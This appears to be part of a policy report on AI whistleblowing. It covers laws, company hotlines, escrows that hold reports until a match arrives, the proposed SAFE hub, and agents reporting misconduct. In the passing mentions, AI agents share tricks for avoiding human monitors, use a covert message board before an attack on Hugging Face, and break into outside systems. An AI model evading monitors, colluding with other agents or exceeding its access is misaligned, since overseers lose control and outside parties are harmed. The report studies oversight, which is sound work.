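Published promises make it easier to report with only partial knowledge. For example, a developer's safety framework might say that outside evaluators will test the same model its staff use. An engineer who knows the evaluators received an older model can then report a breach of SB 53 without knowing why it happened or whether the newer model is dangerous. This works only if the framework is specific, and SB 53 lets developers decide most of the detail.

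The European standard is also easier for partial observers to meet. The directive requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when the person reported it, and it covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen. A data worker can be quite sure what a task sheet contained but unsure what it was for. The worker would still need some reason to connect the information with a breach, so an ordinary serial number would not qualify.

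Officials can help by asking the questions themselves, though someone must first give them a reason to investigate. Grassley's bill would protect people who assist an investigation related to an AI violation or security lapse, without separately requiring each of them to believe that one had occurred. A regulator with one odd report could then ask an evaluator and an engineer for their serial numbers, and neither would need a theory about what the answers meant.

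A law written for partial observers could protect any accurate factual report that a person makes in good faith to a designated government office, even if the person can't say what it shows. Federal law already gives American banks similar protection from lawsuits over the suspicious activity reports they file. The risk is that an employee who expects to lose their job could report a trivial fact to gain protection. Lawmakers could limit this by listing the kinds of fact that count, such as the identity of a tested model, a skipped safety test or an unexplained change in access.

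### How wide protection should be

Bommasani and colleagues recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees, which San Francisco Public Press quotes them as saying brings "stronger accountability benefits". In *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) welcomed the attention to whistleblowing but thought the recommendations fell short of international best practice. San Francisco Public Press also found that American laws for aviation, railways and motor vehicles protect contractors who report safety hazards before any harm occurs. The case for wide protection is particularly strong where knowledge is divided, because the person with the missing information may be a contractor or a tester, and nobody can tell in advance who it will be.

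Developers mainly object that protecting more people would lead to more leaks. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed this point. Gandhi accepted that if too many people qualified, the number who might use the protection unfairly would go "really high". LawAI raises the more specific concern that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's weights or methods by hiring one of the rival's employees, and developers would have less reason to invest in research. A public warning about a dangerous ability might also help others reproduce it. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted California to weigh innovation against reducing material risks.

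These reasons justify restricting who may receive the information much more than restricting who may send it. If trade secrets are the concern, LawAI suggests protecting only reports made to a designated government office that can keep them secure. A contractor's confidential report to such an office reveals nothing to competitors. Protecting a wide range of people would then burden developers mainly with the time spent answering questions about false alarms. It would also require officials who can tell a false alarm from a real one, and LawAI thinks both the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General still need access to that expertise.

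The table lists the main laws and Grassley's bill, which would become the main federal protection if Congress passed it.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees of a frontier developer who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, a covered colleague with authority to act, or a large developer's anonymous channel |
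| California, Labor Code section 1102.5 | Any employee | A breach of any law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to act |
| California, SB 53 incident reports | Anyone, but with no added protection from retaliation | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees and independent contractors, current or former | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
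| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of the AI Act or of other listed EU laws | The employer, a national authority or the AI Office, and the public in limited cases |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and independent contractors, current or former | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or someone with authority at the person's own employer |

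## Channels that collect and combine reports

Whistleblower laws protect some people who report, but somebody still has to receive the report and use it. AI workers can write to a company hotline, a non-profit or a government office. Most of these channels suit a person who has seen the whole of some wrongdoing, such as a bribe, and can describe it alone, but someone who has seen only a fragment can run into trouble at any stage of reporting.

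### Following one report

Suppose the chemist on Project Juniper, who works for a vendor, decides to report the task sheet about nerve agents and guesses that the customer is OpenAI. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains the company's reporting procedure. AIWI rated the policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy that any leading AI company had published, in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

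The policy lets the chemist submit a report, because it covers anyone who provides services to OpenAI. But in a footnote, OpenAI asks outside staff to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. The chemist can't tell who wrote the task sheet, so the report may well go to the vendor, which could lose a large customer by passing it on. If the chemist writes to OpenAI directly and the customer is actually a rival, OpenAI will receive that rival's training instructions.

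OpenAI says it can't see metadata that would identify people who write anonymously to its Integrity Line. The contents of a report are a bigger risk. If only six chemists received a task sheet, quoting it narrows the suspects to those six. AIWI's collection of whistleblowing cases includes public reports that OpenAI built a tool that uses Slack and email to work out which employees had access to leaked information. A chemist could leave out the distinctive details, but someone would need them to connect the report with another.

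OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and then sends it to a suitable team. It may not investigate a report that is "too vague". Under most company policies, the chemist should still have protection despite being unsure. Four developers said their policies protect people who report in good faith without certainty, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). But the team can still close the chemist's report, and a single task sheet is little reason to keep it open.

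OpenAI's Compliance team tracks every concern, so it could look for related reports before closing one, but the published procedure doesn't include this step.

OpenAI investigates misconduct, but gives AI safety concerns a review that it says is not a formal investigation. The reviewers check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. Such a review could have helped in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board but the incident leaders did not. It would help less with Juniper, because if managers were deliberately building something dangerous, the reviewers would find that the decision-makers already had enough information.

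The last step is replying to the reporter. OpenAI normally promises an update within 30 days in misconduct cases, but a data worker's contract may have ended by then. The Integrity Line lets staff put questions to an anonymous reporter, whose answers could supply a missing detail. The true answer to the chemist's own question might be confidential, for example that the data trains a filter against poisoners, in which case the chemist may hear only that the review is over.

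### Company lines and outside help

Anyone can reach Anthropic's anonymous reporting line from a home computer, so people can still use it after leaving the company. They get a password that lets them return to read and send messages. In December 2025, the reports went to Jared Kaplan, then the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned him, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). One person reading every report could notice that two of them fit together. But Kaplan also helps lead the company's research, so he might have to judge complaints about work he had approved. AIWI could not tell how far the policy covers outside workers. A vendor's employee could also write to Anthropic's email address for users of its products, though that address is meant for problems such as ways around a model's safeguards.

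When AIWI wrote, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had not published their policies in full. A data worker can't read an unpublished policy to find out whether it covers vendors' staff.

Reporting internally also carries a risk of retaliation. AIWI cites figures for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which rewards tips about financial wrongdoing. The person had reported internally first in 75% of successful cases in 2021 and in 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. These figures describe different groups, so they don't show how much reporting internally first changes the risk. It plausibly raises it, since an employer can't punish someone for a report it never hears about.

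Many people report internally first anyway. Four of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection went to their employer before going outside. The collection probably makes internal channels look worse than they are, because a worker whose manager fixed the problem would have had no reason to go public.

A worker who isn't sure there is a problem may want to ask an expert first, but doing so informally can put their job at risk. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in October of a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of sending model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. The researchers deny wrongdoing.

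AIWI's *Third Opinion* lets workers ask more safely. A worker sends a question through a tool based on Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AIWI and the worker choose independent experts together, and AIWI arranges an anonymous exchange with them. *Launching Third Opinion* explains that the question must leave out confidential information and anything that could identify the worker or the organisation. The chemist could ask whether an innocent project would ever mark refusals down, and an expert could describe helpful-only models. Such answers should prevent some false alarms. But because questions can't identify the organisation, it would be nearly impossible to tell if the chemist and a cloud engineer were asking about the same developer.

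Psst, a non-profit founded in 2024, tries to bring reports together through an online "safe" it launched in January 2025. TIME reports that workers can talk to a lawyer for free immediately or ask Psst to do nothing until another person raises similar concerns. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a worker who learns of a match can get privileged legal advice, and Psst puts the two people in touch only if both agree. Current and former tech workers anywhere in the world can apply for its help, according to AIWI's *Psst.org*. That probably includes vendors' staff. Psst tells workers not to use a device that has their employer's software on it, which rules out the computers many data workers use for their tasks.

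Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits from 55 employees in a test version of the safe, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. These figures don't include the number of matches. With only 55 depositors spread across the tech industry, the safe was unlikely to match two people who had seen the same AI project.

Government offices accept reports from the widest range of people. Anyone can write to California's Attorney General, the state's Office of Emergency Services or the EU's AI Office, but legal protection depends on the person's job and what they report. In California, an engineer's report may go to the Attorney General while a bystander's report about the same developer goes to the Office of Emergency Services. Nobody will compare the two reports unless an official decides to share them.

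| Channel | Can vendors' staff use it? | Does anyone compare reports? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | Yes, but OpenAI asks them to take some matters to their own employer first | One team tracks all concerns, but the policy includes no comparison |
| Anthropic's anonymous line | Unclear | One officer receives the reports and could notice a pattern |
| AIWI's Third Opinion | Probably, if they work on advanced AI | No, because the questions leave out identifying details |
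| Psst's safe | Probably | Yes, if workers choose to wait for a match |
| California's two offices | Yes | Officials could, but related reports may reach different offices |
| EU AI Office's online tool | Yes | Officials could, since the reports reach one office |

### Holding a report until another arrives

Psst's safe is an information escrow, a service that holds confidential reports and releases them only when a set condition is met. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed the idea, with sexual harassment as a leading example. Several victims of the same powerful colleague may all stay silent because none of them wants to be the first to accuse. With an escrow, a victim gives the accusation to a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if somebody else accuses the same person. Since the second accuser doesn't know about the first, their accounts are harder to dismiss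 as one rumour.

Callisto, an American non-profit, introduced such a system for students on campuses in 2015. In a later version, a survivor enters something that identifies the attacker, such as a phone number or a social media account, and the software encrypts it. If another survivor enters the same identifier, the software detects the match and a counsellor contacts each of them to explain their legal options. Because Callisto compares identifiers, it can match survivors even if their assaults happened years apart and they describe them in completely different words.

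Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst to adapt the method for whistleblowers. Trapp, in *Selfhood in the Shadows*, describes the steps:

1. The worker writes a report and labels it with a company and a type of issue, such as fraud.
2. The worker proves that they belong to an organisation without giving their name. One tool writes a random grocery list, which the worker emails from their work address to their personal one. The employer's mail server automatically adds a digital signature, so the worker can use the signed email to prove that they have an account there.
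3. Software on the worker's device encrypts the report, splits it into fragments and sends them to servers that different organisations run.
4. When enough reports with the same labels have arrived, the servers send their fragments to the recipient, such as Psst, which can put the reports together and decrypt them.

An escrow encourages reports from people who would otherwise say nothing, but it delays reports from people who would have spoken anyway. In the earlier five-observer example, if only 30% of those who saw a sign reported it, 41% of dangerous projects would produce a single report. An escrow that required two reports would leave that one unread.

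The escrow would have to raise the share of people who report from 30% to about 64% to catch as many dangerous projects as an official who acts on every report. It would then flag about 8% of harmless projects, compared with the official's 21%. So an escrow could be the better system if it roughly doubled reporting, but nobody has measured its effect at AI developers. A depositor could also set a date on which the report goes to a lawyer even if no matching report has arrived.

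### When the reports describe different things

Suppose three people have each seen part of one dangerous project. The chemist has the task sheet, a cloud engineer has noticed a customer's load double, and an outside evaluator suspects that the developer supplied a weakened model. All three use an escrow like the one Trapp describes.

The grocery-list test would prove that the chemist works for a vendor, the engineer for a cloud company and the evaluator for a testing firm. Software that sorted reports by verified employer would put theirs in three different groups. They could name the developer instead, but the chemist may not know who it is. They would probably also choose different issues, such as chemical weapons, unusual computing and misleading a tester. Unlike Callisto's users, who have all met the same attacker, these three have no person, event or document in common.

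Looser matching would connect the reports from the chemist, the engineer and the evaluator, but it would also connect many unrelated reports. Imagine that an escrow receives 600 reports a year, divided equally among six developers. If the developer's name alone were enough for a match, there would be 29,700 matching pairs, and nearly every report would open at once. If reports also had to share one of ten equally common issues, the number of pairs would fall to 2,700, but the three reports would no longer match.

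A better form would ask for several facts and allow reports to match on any distinctive one. The chemist and the evaluator might both have seen the same unusual version name. The evaluator and the engineer both know the developer's name and might have noticed something odd in the same week. The evaluator's report could then link the other two, even though no single fact appeared in all three. This would work only if the developer used the same version name with both its vendor and its tester, which it could easily avoid.

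A trusted analyst who read every report could find connections that no form anticipated. But the escrow could then no longer guarantee that nobody will read an unmatched report, and that guarantee is why some people would use it. Trapp's team also explored running the matching software inside a protected part of a computer's processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect. A language model running there could compare the full text of the reports and release only those that seemed related. This might combine the analyst's flexibility with the escrow's privacy, but it is untested for fragments like these.

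No matching method can help with joint evidence, because an evaluator who has only an ordinary serial number has no reason to deposit it.

### A central hub

A June 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities would have relied on officials instead of encryption. It borrowed from how software companies handle security flaws. A researcher reports a flaw privately, and the company gets time to fix it before the public hears. Under the proposal, developers, evaluators and independent researchers would tell a government coordinator when they found that a model could, for example, help someone make a weapon or escape human control. The coordinator would assess the report and pass it to the agencies and companies able to respond. If an unreleased model was very good at breaking into computers, officials and the developer could use it to find and repair weak points in critical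 infrastructure before anyone else had a similar model. Cloud companies could add security around the model.

The coordinator would see reports about many developers, so it could notice patterns that no single developer would see. But the plan was mainly a way to deliver warnings about capabilities that someone had already recognised. It also depended on a shared definition of a dangerous capability, because people who are unsure what counts will send too many reports or too few.

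Congress has not appointed such a coordinator. The federal reporting rule that the plan was meant to strengthen ended when President Biden's executive order was revoked. California and the EU have since begun collecting reports of serious incidents, each under its own law.

The nearest thing to a hub is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which a coalition of more than 120 organisations proposed in August, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would report cases in which an AI agent broke into someone else's system or exposed confidential information, as well as certain near misses. They would tell the victim as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days and, where appropriate, publish the basic facts within 30 days. SAFE would look for recurring failures. Developers, cloud providers and independent researchers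 could join, and governments could observe SAFE but not control it.

OpenAI knew of the Australian Medicare breach by 12 August 2026 but told the responsible agency only on 10 September. Under SAFE's timetable, it would have had to send a confidential report by 18 August and should have told the agency even sooner.

SAFE would not require anyone to report a model that quietly becomes able to design a weapon, because this harms no outside system. The plan also offers members no legal protection for what they disclose, although it is based on NASA's aviation reporting system, in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that companies want to share anyway. This is believable when a company is the victim of a routine attack by outsiders, but less so when its own agent has broken the law. The plan is untested, and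 the coalition was still asking for comments on its draft in August.

### Interviews and whistleblowers under a treaty

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement between governments to limit AI development. Two of them, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, rely on what people inside the projects have seen. Whistleblower programmes work best if a cheating government needs many accomplices and can't count on their loyalty, and interviews work only if those accomplices are bad at lying.

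Interviews have an advantage over hotlines when knowledge is divided, because interviewees can provide useful information without suspecting anything. An inspector can ask fifty employees which version of a model they used in March and compare their answers. A mismatch could expose a hidden model.

Scher points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors a right to interview staff at chemical plants. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct, but a witness might then have to accuse their government in front of its officials. The number of people to interview seems manageable. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers worldwide could be relevant, and interviewing 20,000 of them for an hour each would keep about a dozen interviewers busy for a year, not counting preparation. Including data workers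 would add many more people.

Scher also proposes paying whistleblowers. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a secret government project would probably need safety more than money, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the whistleblower's whole family.

Rules could also require developers to submit regular statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each stating that no banned research was under way. A cheating company would then have to find five people willing to lie, unless it chose employees who didn't know about the research and could sign honestly. The statements would be stronger evidence if inspectors picked the signatories and each signatory listed the projects they had access to.

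A government can also order its own staff to report. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report any activities that might fall outside the agency's legal charter. Their answers ran to almost 700 pages. Because of the order, even employees who might never have called a hotline had to consider whether they had something to report.

### When agents do the reporting

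As AI agents do more AI research, they will see more of the evidence of misconduct. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that agents doing this research can already read a company's files and Slack messages, while the models that monitor them can read the logs of both people and other agents. Developers could probably train both to look into signs of misconduct and report what they find, for example through the company's internal whistleblowing channel. In September 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research responded to this shift with a hotline for AI agents to report other agents.

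An agent with wide access could notice connections that no single employee would see. But a company decides which files its agents may open, so need-to-know rules can limit agents as easily as people. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so five reports from them may be only slightly better evidence than one. Agents may also protect each other, as some did on the German wiki when they shared tricks for avoiding human monitors.

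Someone who receives such a report may have trouble telling what sent it and whether any of it is true. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails he had received, which he called "vaguely coherent". The sender of one claimed to be a Claude agent with $4.75 in a digital wallet and orders to turn it into $10 within a day. A hotline could ask the agent's operator to confirm where a report came from, but this would alert the operator, who might be the person the agent was reporting.

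### What could go wrong

A channel that accepts fragments from every data worker, engineer and agent could receive far more reports than its staff can read. Banks' suspicious activity reports already cause this problem. The channel could store most reports as searchable records, and investigate only when a new report matched an earlier one or was serious enough on its own. Software could do much of the sorting, but nobody knows how often it would discard an important report that looked dull. Staff could find out by planting test reports.

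Some reports will be mistaken and a few will be malicious. Verifying a reporter's employer keeps out strangers, but not an employee with a grudge. Two friends could also get a false report through an escrow that requires two reports. Requiring the reports to come from different organisations would make this harder and reduce the risk of counting one rumour twice, but it would exclude two engineers at the same developer who had both seen something real. A better general safeguard is to begin by asking the developer a question, which does little harm if the report is false. If the question could expose the reporter, an official could ask several developers the same question.

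An employer could also use the escrow to look for informers. It could have a loyal employee deposit a vague report about the company and wait to hear of a match, which would reveal that somebody else had reported. Lawyers could reduce this risk by reading both reports before telling either person about the match. Psst protects people's names by connecting them only if both agree, but each learns that the other exists when Psst asks for their agreement.

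Reports can leak trade secrets, and a report about a weapons project could contain instructions for making the weapon. The first form should therefore ask for the project's code name, the dates and a short description of the problem, but not the document itself. An official with secure systems could ask for the document later. Two people who had the same document could each submit its digital fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the text. Matching fingerprints would show that they had the same document without revealing its contents. Changing one letter produces a different fingerprint, so this method would fail whenever a vendor gave each worker a slightly different task sheet.

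Finally, a central store would attract foreign spies, because it would hold many companies' worst problems and clues to which of their employees were unhappy. Splitting each report among several servers is the strongest defense so far, because a thief would have to break into several of them and would still get only encrypted text. Matched reports become readable on the recipient's computer, so that machine needs the best protection. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* recommends combining split storage with protected processors, so that users don't have to trust any one operator. The tools the lab has released are prototypes that have not yet faced an attack by a determined intelligence agency.

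Under SAFE's draft rules, members would preserve detailed evidence, such as the agents' prompts and credentials. If they kept it on their own systems and sent the hub only a summary, someone who broke into the hub would get less. But the hub would have to ask members to search their records for a match, and members would need to keep those records long enough for those searches.

Deleting old reports would also limit what a thief could steal, but a partial report can take time to become useful. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board around 26 May 2026, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A system that deleted unmatched reports after 30 days would have deleted a report of this before the attack began.
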